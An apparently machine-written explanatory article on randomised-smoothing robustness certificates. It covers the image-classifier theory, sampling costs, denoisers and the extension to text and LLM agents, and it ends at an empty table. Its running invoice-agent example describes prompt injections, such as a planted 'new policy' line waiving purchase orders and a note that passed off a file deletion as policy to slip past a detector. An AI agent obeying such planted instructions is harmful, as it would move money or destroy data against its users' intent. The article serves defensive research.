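# Randomised smoothing for language-model agents: which robustness guarantees carry over from image classifiers to text and multi-agent systems

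## What does a robustness certificate promise?

Randomised smoothing is a way to prove that small changes to a machine-learning system's input cannot change its result. The system runs a model on many randomly altered copies of the input and takes a vote. The margin of the vote determines how large a change would have to be before it could overturn the result. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the tightest possible version of this guarantee for image classifiers in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Researchers have since tried to extend it to language models and software agents, which take in documents and conversations and produce sentences and actions. How much of the guarantee carries over depends on what it covers for image classifiers.

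### Classifiers, agents and the attacks on them

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph, or "spam" or "not spam" for a message. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn the assignment from labelled examples. An attacker can often make a network put an image in a different category by altering it so slightly that no person would notice. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. In a much-reproduced case, a network labels a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after someone has added faint noise to it. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) defines an adversarial example for an input x as an input x′ such that d(x, x′) ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ f(x), where f is the classifier, d is a measure of distance and ε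 is a small number.

A language model takes in text and produces text. An agent runs such a model in a loop. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the terminology report of the US standards agency NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes how the surrounding software prompts the model, uses the output to choose and call a tool, and feeds the tool's result into the next prompt. The tool may be a search engine, a database or a payment service. A pipeline is a sequence of such steps, sometimes with several models, in which each step uses the output of earlier ones.

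Suppose a company uses an agent to handle invoices. A supplier emails to ask for €4,800. The agent reads the email, looks up the supplier in the accounts database, compares the sum with the purchase order, and either approves the payment or holds it for a member of staff.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of attack on such systems by who the attacker is. In a jailbreak, the user works against the intentions of the model's designer, for instance to get instructions that the designer trained the model to refuse. In a prompt injection, an outsider works against the intentions of the user by planting instructions in material that the agent will read. (NIST calls this "indirect" prompt injection.) The payment agent mainly faces prompt injection, since anyone can send it an email. A fraudster might add a line saying that, under a new policy,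 invoices from this supplier need no purchase order. Nasr and colleagues report a real example of this trick, in which a note got past a detector by presenting the deletion of a file as company policy for every rescheduled meeting. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the underlying problem is that instructions and data reach a language model through the same channel.

### Why researchers turned to proofs

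An empirical defence is one that has withstood the attacks tried on it so far. As Cohen and colleagues point out, researchers can usually report only that a specific attack failed to find an adversarial example against such a defence, and a better attack may find one later.

This happened repeatedly with image classifiers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences without proofs that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Attackers of neural networks usually follow the gradient, which is computed from the network and indicates which small change to the input will do most damage. Seven of the nine defences relied on making the gradient unusable or misleading, in some cases without their designers intending it. Adversarial examples still existed, but the usual search no longer found them. By approximating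 the missing gradients and averaging over the random steps, Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these defences completely and one partly, while keeping to the limits on the attacker that the designers had set. They note that a defender has to show that no attack works, while an attacker needs to find only one that does.

Defences for language models have repeated the pattern. Nasr and colleagues tuned their attacks to each of twelve recent defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. For most of the twelve, the success rate rose above 90%. They conclude that failing to break a defence in testing does not prove that the defence is robust. Tests that use a fixed list of old attacks miss what an attacker can learn by reading the system's response and revising the next attempt, namely "where the defense holds and where it gives way" (*A Layered Input-Output Defense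 for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, 2026). Newer evaluations therefore let the attacker adapt. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), the attacker may query the defended agent for up to ten rounds and refines the attack separately for each defence. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) lists protection against prompt injection among model developers' "ongoing work".

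A certificate is meant to avoid the race between attacks and defences by proving robustness to every change in a declared set, including changes that no attacker has yet thought of. Exact certification methods determine whether a harmful change of a given size exists for a given input. Conservative methods, including randomised smoothing, either produce a proof or decline to. Cohen and colleagues stress that these methods may decline even when no harmful change exists, so a missing certificate is not evidence that one does.

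Vassilev and colleagues name two methods of certifying robustness that have held up, formal verification and randomised smoothing. Formal verification analyses the network's internal arithmetic, which takes so much computation and scales so poorly that the method has been confined to fairly small networks. Smoothing only requires running the model, and the theorem of Cohen and colleagues makes no assumptions about the model's internals. Smoothing is therefore a candidate for language models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

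### The five parts of a certificate

A certificate for the invoice email might read, with invented numbers, "The agent decides by a vote over copies of this email with random words hidden. The decision is 'hold', and it stays 'hold' for every version of the email that differs from this one in at most five words. The chance that random sampling led to a false certificate is at most 0.001." Every certificate based on smoothing has five parts: the system it covers, the perturbation set, the property preserved, the source of randomness and the confidence level.

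The proof covers only the smoothed system, which is the original model (called the base model) combined with the random alterations and the vote. If a company certifies this system but then runs the agent only once per email to save money, it has no certificate for what it is running. The proof also covers only the steps included in the vote, so if the vote covers just the step that reads the email, the proof does not extend to the database lookup or the call that moves the money.

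The perturbation set is the set of changes against which the proof holds. For images it is usually a ball containing all images within a certain distance of the original. In the distance measure that Cohen and colleagues use, a radius of 1.0 lets the attacker change one pixel across its whole range of brightness, or a thousand pixels by about 3% of that range each. The proof does not cover images outside the ball, and real attackers have no reason to stay inside it. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking or blurring pictures. Cropping can move an image far from the original in pixel distance while a person still recognises it at once.

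For text, even the choice of distance measure is unsettled. Delattre and Cao (2025), in *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks*, observe that there is no clear definition of a small change to a prompt, and that attackers who target a model's behaviour need not keep to any limit on the size of their changes. A certificate for the invoice email might cover changes of up to five words, but a fraudster could add three fluent paragraphs.

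A certificate must also specify what the proof preserves. For a classifier, this is the label. For the payment agent, the company could ask that the decision never changes in either direction, or only that no change within the set turns "hold" into "approve". The difference matters because a smoothed system can also abstain when the vote is too close. Cohen and colleagues warn that an attacker can force frequent abstentions with changes slightly smaller than the certified radius. If abstentions go to a member of staff, the one-way property still protects the company's money, but an attacker could overload staff with invoices to review. If the output is a written reply instead of a decision, somebody must first define when two replies count as the same.

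In the example, the randomness comes from hiding words. The company has to control it, and the sender must not be able to predict it. Athalye and colleagues make the standard assumption that the attacker knows the model, the defence and the probabilities from which the defence draws, but not the draws themselves. Language models add their own randomness, since the same prompt can produce different text each time. This alone doesn't invalidate the guarantee, because the theorem of Cohen and colleagues allows the base model to be a random function. A changing environment is a bigger problem. If someone edits the supplier's record halfway through the thousand runs behind a vote, the runs no longer estimate a single probability, so the calculation is no longer justified.

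Readers can easily misread a certificate's confidence level. Cohen and colleagues ran the model on 100,000 noisy copies of each image and accepted a failure rate of 0.001, meaning a chance of at most one in a thousand that unlucky sampling produces a false certificate. It does not mean that one attack in a thousand succeeds. If the sampling was not misleading, no attack inside the perturbation set changes the smoothed system's answer. The certificate gives no guarantee about attacks outside the set. The failure rate applies to each certificate separately, so a company that certifies its decisions on 10,000 emails at this level should expect up to ten false certificates on average. Lowering the rate takes more samples or a smaller certified radius, and each sample requires a complete run of the system being certified. A run takes little compute for an image network but much more for an agent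 that calls a large model several times per email.

### Stability and correctness

A certificate of this kind shows that an answer does not change, but not whether it is right. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a classifier that gives every input the same class with probability 0.75. The classifier is certified at every input but is useless. An agent that approves every invoice would have the same problem.

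In experiments, researchers guard against this by reporting certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a system both answers correctly and certifies at a given radius. Calculating it requires knowing the correct answer for each input, which is not available for an incoming email.

The company also cannot tell from a certificate whether an email is already the product of an attack. If a fraudster changed at most five words of an honest email, a five-word certificate for the received email also covers the honest version, so the system makes the same decision on both and the tampering has no effect. But if the fraudster changed fifty words or wrote the whole email from scratch, the procedure may still issue a certificate, which proves only that five more changes would not alter the system's decision. Cullen and colleagues state as a theorem that the existence of a certificate gives no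 information about whether someone has attacked the input. They fear that the word "guarantee" will lead users to drop other precautions, and they call the likely result security theatre. They also consider the reply that a partial guarantee is better than none. That reply seems mathematically fair, since their complaint is largely about how buyers will interpret a certificate, but a partial guarantee helps only a company that knows which attackers its perturbation set leaves out.

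Text poses a further difficulty because a small edit can change the correct answer, which rarely happens with images. Faint changes to a few pixels don't turn a cat into a dog, so the label should stay the same. In an invoice, replacing the account number is a one-word change, and it ought to turn "approve" into "hold". A proof that "approve" survives every one-word change would therefore prove that the agent ignores the account number. The company would do better to certify only "hold" decisions, or to remove such fields from the text and check them by other means.

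The published work closest to the payment example takes the second course. *CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, 2026) considers an agent that proposes to approve a transaction after a tool has returned a structured record with a source and a risk score. A separate gate decides whether the action may go ahead. It reads the record and the proposed action but none of the free text, so an injected instruction can influence what the agent proposes but not the gate's verdict on a given proposal. The gate allows the action only if it would be safe for every record within a declared distance of the one received, such as one mistake about the source plus a small error in the score. The property preserved is therefore safety under a policy, which is closer to correctness than sameness is. If the company can write its payment policy as executable rules, *CAGE* certifies the policy itself. If the gate is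 a model that learned the policy from examples, the certificate covers only the gate, and Delattre and colleagues have to measure separately how often the gate and the policy agree.

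## How does randomised smoothing certify an image classifier?

The proof compares two distributions of noisy images, one centred on the image the system received and the other on a version altered by an attacker. If the alteration is small compared with the noise, the distributions overlap so much that any classifier must give each class a similar share of the votes on both. A class that wins by a wide margin on one therefore also wins on the other. The certified radius is the size of the largest alteration for which the margin is wide enough to guarantee the same winner.

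### From privacy to a tight bound

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, took this argument from the study of databases. Differential privacy is a way of publishing statistics without exposing the people behind them. It adds randomness to a computation A so that changing one record in a database d, which gives a neighbouring database d′, barely changes the probability of any set S of results:

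P(A(d) ∈ S) ≤ e^β · P(A(d′) ∈ S) + γ

Here β and γ are small numbers that measure how much privacy is lost. Lecuyer and colleagues treated an image as a database and its pixels as the records. Their system, PixelDP, adds noise to the image or to an early layer of the network. The guarantee also holds for whatever the network computes afterwards, because further processing cannot make a private result less private.

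The average score of each label then obeys the same inequality. No permitted alteration can reverse the order of the top two labels if the leader's average score is more than e^(2β) times the runner-up's, plus (1 + e^β)γ. One factor of e^β allows for a fall in the leader's score and the other for a rise in the runner-up's. For a given amount of noise, β grows in proportion to the length of the alteration, so the system can search for the longest alteration at which the condition still holds.

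PixelDP produced the first certificates for a large network on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. Its certified accuracy was 60% at a radius of 0.1, and the noise lowered ordinary accuracy by 8.5 percentage points.

These certificates understated the system's robustness. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, a leading class with 90% of the vote and a runner-up with 10%, the privacy argument certifies a radius of about 0.20. Cohen and colleagues dropped differential privacy and directly worked out the worst possible behaviour of a classifier with those vote shares, which gives a radius of 0.64. They also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from the same information.

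*Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026), which takes the privacy route, reports that training on adversarial examples raised certified accuracy by 8.3 percentage points at a threshold of 0.05 and by 10.7 points at 0.10. The tests used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. At a threshold of 0.20, certified accuracy was zero with or without this training.

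### Deriving the radius

To a computer, an image x is a list of d numbers. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 150,528 of them, each between 0 (dark) and 1 (bright). Let f be the base model, and let η be a list of d independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to give to a noisy copy:

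g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + η) = c) is largest

The winning class is A, its probability is p_A, and the runner-up's probability is p_B. The attacker adds a list of changes δ, whose length ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The function Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because 90% of draws fall below a point 1.28 standard deviations above the mean.

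The theorem of Cohen and colleagues states that g(x + δ) = A for every δ shorter than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The proof compares X, the distribution of noisy copies of x, with Y, the distribution of noisy copies of x + δ. The defender knows only that f returns A with probability p_A on X, so the proof has to allow for the worst f that fits this fact. That worst f returns A with probability p_A on X but with the lowest possible probability on Y.

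The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, identifies this region. The region must have X-probability p_A and as little Y-probability as possible. It is built by adding points in increasing order of the ratio of Y's density to X's density, until its X-probability reaches p_A. Any other region with the same X-probability replaces some of these points with points whose ratio is at least as high, so its Y-probability cannot be lower.

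For two normal distributions of equal spread σ, the ratio of the shifted density to the original density at a point z is exp((δ·z)/σ² + c), where c is a constant. The product δ·z measures how far z lies in the direction of the attacker's change δ, so all points equally far along that direction have the same ratio. The ratio is lowest at the points furthest in the opposite direction. The worst region for A is therefore a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ.

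This reduces a problem in 150,528 dimensions to one. Along the direction of δ, with x at zero, X is an ordinary bell curve with standard deviation σ. A half-space that holds p_A of it must end at σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The cloud Y has the same shape, but its centre has moved a distance ‖δ‖ towards the boundary. The share of Y that remains in the region is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

The same argument in reverse limits the runner-up, whose worst region lies at the far end in the attacker's direction. Its share of Y can grow to at most

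Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ)

Class A is sure to keep the lead as long as its lowest possible share exceeds the runner-up's highest. Because Φ is strictly increasing, this holds when Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ > Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ. Solving for ‖δ‖ gives the formula for R.

For example, with σ = 0.5, p_A ≥ 0.9 and p_B ≤ 0.1, the two inverse values are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. An alteration of length 0.3 could at worst reduce the leading class from 90% to 75% of the vote and raise the runner-up from 10% to 25%. At a length of 0.64, the two could tie at 50%.

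### What "tight" means here

The half-space is itself a possible classifier, so for any alteration longer than R, Cohen and colleagues can construct a base model that has exactly the stated vote shares but whose smoothed answer changes. Certifying any alteration longer than R therefore requires more information about the base model than p_A and p_B.

A smoothed classifier may be much more robust than its certificate guarantees, because the decision regions of real networks are not half-spaces. Cohen and colleagues construct a simple classifier whose smoothed version returns the same class everywhere, even though the radius the theorem certifies can be arbitrarily close to zero. For a two-class linear classifier, by contrast, the certified radius equals the true distance to the decision boundary.

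The alterations the theorem covers are tiny compared with the noise. Spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers of an ImageNet picture, a radius of 0.5 allows each number to change by about 0.0013, a third of one grey level on the usual scale of 256. A person would not notice such a change. Noise with σ = 0.5 is visible to anyone, because it typically shifts each number by half the full range of brightness. Its total length is about 194, compared with the radius of 0.5.

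### Estimating the vote

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so the system estimates it from a sample of noisy copies. In the certification algorithm of Cohen and colleagues, the system first runs the base model on 100 noisy copies and takes the most frequent class as its guess for A. It then runs the model on 100,000 new noisy copies and counts how many receive that class. To allow for sampling error, it uses this count to compute a lower confidence bound p on p_A. If p is above one half, the system returns the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p); otherwise it abstains.

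This simpler formula for the radius assumes that the runner-up class receives all the remaining probability, so that p_B = 1 − p. Cohen and colleagues found that votes against the top class tend to go to a single other class, so this assumption usually makes the radius only slightly smaller.

The system needs fresh copies to measure the winner's lead, because reusing the votes that chose the winner would favour whichever class had gained votes by chance. A wrong guess from the first 100 copies does little harm. A class that is not the true winner has a probability of at most one half, so its lower bound will exceed one half only through sampling error, which the failure rate already allows for.

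The lower bound on p_A is the Clopper–Pearson bound. Suppose k of n copies vote for A, and the accepted failure rate is α. The bound is the value of p at which k or more votes for A would have a probability of exactly α. If the true probability were any lower, a count that high would have a probability below α. Establishing that p_A is at least 0.9 with α = 0.001 requires about 90,300 votes out of 100,000, or 99 out of 100.

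A user who doesn't need a certified radius can use a faster prediction algorithm. It compares the two highest class counts and abstains unless a fair coin would be unlikely to produce such an uneven split. With probability at least 1 − α, it either abstains or returns the class that the smoothed classifier would give with unlimited sampling. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images when it used 100 noisy copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Most of the images it abstained on with 100 copies were ones that the smoothed classifier gets wrong, so accuracy fell only to 65%, from 69% with 10,000. On 2019 hardware, a prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds and a certificate took 110 seconds.

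### How far a sample can reach

Even a perfect vote supports only a limited radius. If all n copies vote for A, the Clopper–Pearson bound is the value of p for which pⁿ = α, or p = α^(1/n). The largest radius that n copies can ever certify is therefore

R = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n))

The following table applies this formula with a failure rate of 0.001. The last column gives the smallest vote share that produces any certificate.

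| Noisy copies | Largest radius | Largest radius at σ = 0.5 | Smallest sufficient vote share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.003σ | 0.0015 | 100% |
| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.75 | 66% |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 1.23 | 55% |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 1.60 | 51.6% |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 1.91 | 50.5% |

The returns diminish quickly. A radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 unanimous copies, and 5σ takes about 24 million.

Very small samples cannot certify anything. The lower bound must exceed one half, which requires the number of copies, n, to be greater than log₂(1/α), even if every vote agrees. For a failure rate α of 0.001, this means at least ten copies. A fair coin lands heads nine times in a row with probability 1 in 512, so nine matching votes are too few to rule out, at this failure rate, that the class has a probability of only one half. Ten are enough, because the probability of ten heads in a row is 1 in 1,024.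 A failure rate of 0.05 requires at least five copies. A system that polls three copies may still be harder to attack than the base model, but it cannot certify a prediction at either failure rate.

Running a small image network 100,000 times is practical, but not if the model takes several seconds per run. What the owner of a slower model can certify therefore depends largely on the left-hand column of the table.

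### Accuracy against noise

Raising σ can increase the certified radius given by the formula, but the theorem is only useful if the base model still recognises the noisy images, and more noise makes that harder.

A network trained only on clean images does badly on noisy ones. When Lecuyer and colleagues trained without noise, certified accuracy fell almost to zero. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained each base model on noisy copies of the images, using the same noise level σ as for certification. Training with a different σ lowered certified accuracy, and too little noise seemed to do more harm than too much.

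In their tests on 500 ImageNet images, adding more noise lowered accuracy on clean images but allowed certificates with larger radii. With σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier was right on 67% of clean images, and its certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 49%. With σ = 1.0, accuracy on clean images fell to 44%, but 12% of the images were classified correctly with a certified radius of at least 3.0.

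Better base models have since improved the trade-off considerably, mainly by cleaning the noisy picture before classifying it. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues trace this approach to work by Salman and colleagues in 2020. The certificate remains valid because the theorem applies to any base model, including a denoiser combined with an ordinary classifier. In 2022 Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models suit this task because they generate images by removing noise step by step. Carlini and colleagues used only one step, because a long sequence would be slow and would accumulate errors.

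The denoiser sometimes misestimates the noise and returns a clean-looking picture that differs from the original. To prepare the classifier for this, Hedayatnia and colleagues search for noise that leads to especially misleading reconstructions and train the classifier on them. The table below gives certified accuracy on ImageNet in per cent, which at radius 0 is the accuracy of the smoothed classifier. The rows for 2019 come from Cohen and colleagues, and the two rows for a standard denoiser come from *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025). The last row gives the results of Hedayatnia and colleagues, using the better of two noise levels at each radius.

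| System | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-trained network, σ = 0.25 (2019) | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise-trained network, σ = 0.5 (2019) | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise-trained network, σ = 1.0 (2019) | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 | 12 |
| Standard denoiser, σ = 0.5 | 74 | 64 | 52 | 35 | 0 | – |
| Standard denoiser, σ = 1.0 | 56 | 48 | 37 | 29 | 24 | – |
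| Denoiser and specially trained classifier (2025) | 79 | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 | 29 |

The sampling ceiling causes many of the zeros. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 noisy copies, no certified radius can reach 2.0, however good the network is.

The last row needs some caution because it rests on 100 test images, which gives a measured accuracy of 74% a standard error of more than four percentage points. But the special training beat ordinary fine-tuning by between one and seven points at all six radii that Hedayatnia and colleagues tested, so the improvement is probably real even if its size is uncertain. Between 2019 and 2025, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 rose from about a half to between two thirds and three quarters. The perturbation set stayed the same, and a change of that radius spread evenly over the image still shifts each pixel value by a third of a grey level.

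Denoising also makes every run slower. In the ImageNet timings of *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026), a diffusion pipeline took more than eight times as long as plain smoothing. The paper's own method is 9 to 12 times faster than the diffusion pipelines but has lower certified accuracy.

Another weakness is that a single σ cannot suit every image. Sun and colleagues use one smoothed classifier to choose the noise level for each image and another to classify the image with that noise. They prove that the certificate holds as long as the chosen level stays the same throughout the certified ball, and they have checked their proofs in the proof-checking language Lean. The final radius is the smaller of the radii for the noise level and the class, and the two failure rates add up.

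The Neyman–Pearson argument doesn't adapt well to noise that varies with the input, so Sun and colleagues use a different proof of the same radius. Their proof uses Φ⁻¹ to convert the vote share into standard deviations, then shows that the converted value changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance.

On ImageNet, the fine-tuned system reaches a certified accuracy of 61% at a radius of 0.5, 48% at 1.0 and 17% at 2.0. The standard denoiser with a fixed σ of 0.5 does better at 0.5 and 1.0 but certifies nothing at 2.0. A well-chosen fixed noise level does better at any single radius on this dataset, so the fine-tuned system's advantage is that it covers both small and large radii.

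### Cheaper certificates

The number of runs has become the main practical obstacle. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, report that each input usually requires 10,000 to 100,000. They replace most of these runs by using a linear approximation of the network to predict how noise in the image will affect the score for each class, then sampling from a simple distribution fitted to the result. This reduced the computation needed for a certificate by a factor of nearly ten on standard benchmarks and up to 494 on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi.

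In ordinary smoothing, the Clopper–Pearson bound is calculated from the base model's votes. Here it is calculated from draws from the fitted distribution, so it applies to the smoothed classifier only if the approximation is good enough. Lin and colleagues offer a theoretical justification for their certificates' validity, but the approximation still needs a check that direct sampling doesn't require.

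Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, took a different approach and openly weakened the guarantee. Their proxy certificate replaces the full test with one that needs less computation. It runs the model on a single noisy copy of the input and approves the input if the score for the predicted class is above a threshold.

To set the threshold, the defender collects 200 to 500 unlabelled, unaltered images of the kind the system will receive and runs the full certification on each. Only images that fail it can lead to a wrong approval, so the defender chooses the lowest threshold at which noisy copies of the failing images pass rarely enough. This guarantees that, on average over future inputs, an attacker will both change the prediction and obtain an approval in at most 5% of cases.

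During calibration, the permitted rate must be below 5% because the attacker may alter future inputs. The same half-space calculation as before shows that the rate must not exceed Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ), where r is the radius to be certified. With σ = 0.5, this limit is 2.7% at a radius of 0.14, 0.4% at 0.5, and less than 0.1% at 0.75, which is too low to establish with 500 images.

In experiments on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, a standard image network, the proxy's certified accuracy fell as the radius grew. At a radius of 0.14, full smoothing reached a certified accuracy of 56% with 2,000 runs per image, while the proxy reached 49% with 51 runs, 50 to choose the label and one for the approval. At a radius of 0.5, smoothing reached 48% and the proxy 28%, and at 0.75 the proxy certified nothing. The defender can also use the proxy as a filter and run the full certification only on the inputs it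 rejects. At a radius of 0.14, that took 829 runs per image on average, a reduction by a factor of 2.4.

A guarantee that holds on average over inputs is much weaker than a certificate for each input. Zargarbashi and colleagues point out that the error rate can exceed 5% for particular classes, and that their guarantee assumes the attacker does not control which kinds of input arrive. Relying on this guarantee is reasonable for auditing a large collection of images, but less so where an attacker can keep submitting whatever kind of input the proxy handles worst. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest uses in which an occasional error is tolerable.

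They also compare smoothing with deterministic methods, which derive a certificate from the structure of the network and need only one run. The best deterministic method they list certifies 41% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.14. The comparison is rough because the networks differ. Smoothing still seems to achieve higher certified accuracy, but it needs many more runs.

### Why many small changes are harder to cover

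So far, the size of an alteration has meant its overall length. Another common measure is the maximum norm, which is the largest change to any single number. An attacker limited by this norm may change every pixel, as long as no pixel changes by much. Lecuyer and colleagues give a change in lighting as an example.

The maximum-norm radius that smoothing certifies shrinks as images grow. If an attacker changes each of an image's d numbers by r, the total change has Euclidean length r√d, so a Gaussian certificate of radius R covers a maximum norm of only R/√d. For an ImageNet picture, √d is about 388, so the radius of 0.64 from the worked example becomes 0.0017, or 0.4 of a grey level. A more careful proof cannot increase this radius, because the tightness theorem shows that the vote shares alone cannot certify any change outside the ball of radius R.

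The same factor of √d appears in PixelDP. Lecuyer and colleagues thought that tighter bounds might make the defence practical for this kind of attack, but the factor is exact when the noise is added directly to the image.

Changing the shape of the noise doesn't remove the problem either. Suppose the defender adds independent noise of any shape with standard deviation σ to each of the picture's d numbers, and the attacker adds r to each. A base model could average the differences from the original picture, which reduces the noise's standard deviation to σ/√d but leaves the attacker's shift at r. Once r is several times σ/√d, such a model can distinguish the altered picture from the original almost every time and answer differently.

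A certificate that holds for every possible base model must also hold for this one. When the winning class has 90% of the vote, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality shows that no such certificate can exceed 4σ/√d. At σ = 0.5, that is 1.3 grey levels for an ImageNet picture. Blum and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, and Kumar and colleagues published more general results of this kind in 2020.

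The limit depends on σ as well as on d, and larger images tolerate more noise. Cohen and colleagues show that doubling an image's height and width lets the defender double σ, because averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise. The certified radius in overall length then doubles, but so does √d, so the permitted change per number stays the same.

### What the proof assumes

The derivation uses several properties of image classification that are easy to overlook, because images have them automatically.

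An image is a fixed-length list of numbers. Adding noise to it gives another valid input, and the distance between two inputs is the length of their difference. The step showing that the worst-case classifier is a half-space relied on this geometry and on the noise being normally distributed. There is no halfway point between two words, so text requires discrete noise and a new calculation of the worst case.

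The defender controls the noise. The attacker must not be able to influence its spread, because both clouds must have the same shape and differ only in their centre. The system of Sun and colleagues meets this condition by certifying its choice of noise level. The draws must also stay secret, as with the invoice email, because someone who knew the noise patterns in advance could design an image that fails on those patterns.

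An image classifier chooses from a finite list of labels, so the same label can receive many votes. Cohen and colleagues' algorithm needs one label to receive more than half of the probability. If a model rarely gives the same output twice, no output will come close to that share.

The runs are independent, like tosses of one coin. If earlier runs influenced later ones, for example through a shared memory, 100,000 votes might contain no more information than a few hundred independent ones, and the Clopper–Pearson bound would be too optimistic.

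Finally, the theorem covers one decision about one input, with the attacker choosing δ before the system votes. The proof does not cover an attacker who sees the result and then chooses the next input, or a decision that changes later inputs.

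## What replaces Gaussian noise when the input is text?

For text, defenders replace Gaussian noise with random edits, such as hiding, deleting or swapping words. The proof still compares two distributions of altered copies, but it relies on counting copies instead of measuring distances. The resulting certificates typically cover only one to eight changed words.

### Noise on words and noise on embeddings

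A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by its number in a fixed vocabulary. RoBERTa, which several of the experiments below use, has a vocabulary of 50,265 tokens. The numbers are only labels, so adding 0.4 to token 1,204 does not give a token, and token 1,205 may have an unrelated meaning.

The model's first layer converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a defender can add Gaussian noise to these embeddings. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues then applies to the rest of the network. It covers all embeddings within the certified radius, but an attacker who types text can only produce the embeddings of actual words. If the nearest other word lies 1.2 away, a certificate with a radius of 0.64 is valid but covers no text except the original.

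A larger radius may cover some replacements, but the radius needed grows with their number, because r replacements at a distance of D each move the text by D√r. The radius also has no fixed meaning across models. If an engineer multiplies every embedding by ten and makes the next layer divide by ten, the model behaves as before but all distances are ten times as large. Inserted words don't fit this framework, because each one adds an embedding and there is no standard distance between lists of different lengths.

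### The worst case for discrete noise

Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, extended the worst-case argument to discrete noise. Let x be the original text and x′ the attacked one. For every possible altered copy z, the proof compares the probabilities that x and x′ produce it:

ratio(z) = P(z from x) / P(z from x′)

As with Gaussian noise, the proof assumes the worst base model that fits A's vote share p_A. This model returns A on the copies with the highest ratios until their total probability under x reaches p_A. Their total probability under x′ is the lowest vote share that A can have after the attack. The certified radius is the largest number of changes for which this share stays above one half, whatever the changes are.

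The only new complication is that many copies can have the same ratio. If the worst model reaches p_A partway through such a group, it returns A on only a fraction of the group.

Lee and colleagues applied this to noise that keeps each value in the input with a fixed probability and otherwise replaces it with a random other value. (SmoothLLM, a jailbreak defence, replaces characters at random in a similar way.) Suppose the noise keeps each brightness value in an image with probability 0.1, there are 255 other possible values, and the attacker changes one value. A copy shows the original value at that position with probability 0.1 if it comes from x, but 0.9/255, or about 0.0035, if it comes from x′. In the worst case, the model returns A on every copy that shows the original value, so the attack can reduce A's share of the vote by up to 9.65 percentage points. To certify a single change,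 A therefore needs more than 59.65% of the vote.

### Hiding most of the words

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, hid input values instead of randomly changing them. Applied to an email of n words, their method keeps the words at k random positions and replaces each of the others with a blank marker. The base model then classifies the resulting text.

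Suppose an attacker replaces r words. If none of the r positions is visible in a copy, the honest and attacked emails give identical copies, and the base model treats them alike. There are C(n,k) ways to choose k positions out of n, and C(n−r,k) of them avoid all the replaced words. The attacker can therefore influence only a share Δ of the copies:

Δ = 1 − C(n−r,k) / C(n,k)

No class can gain or lose more than Δ of the vote, so the answer stays A as long as p_A − Δ > 1/2.

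The general argument gives the same result. A copy that shows an original word at a changed position cannot come from the attacked email, so its likelihood ratio is infinite. In the worst case, the model returns A on every such copy, and the attack lowers A's vote share by exactly Δ. The vote share alone therefore cannot justify a larger certificate.

For a 100-word email with five words visible and three replaced, the share of unaffected copies is (95 × 94 × 93)/(100 × 99 × 98) = 0.856, so Δ = 0.144. The table gives the vote share that A must exceed for other numbers of replaced words.

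| Replaced words | Largest shift in the vote (Δ) | Vote share A must exceed |
|---|---|---|
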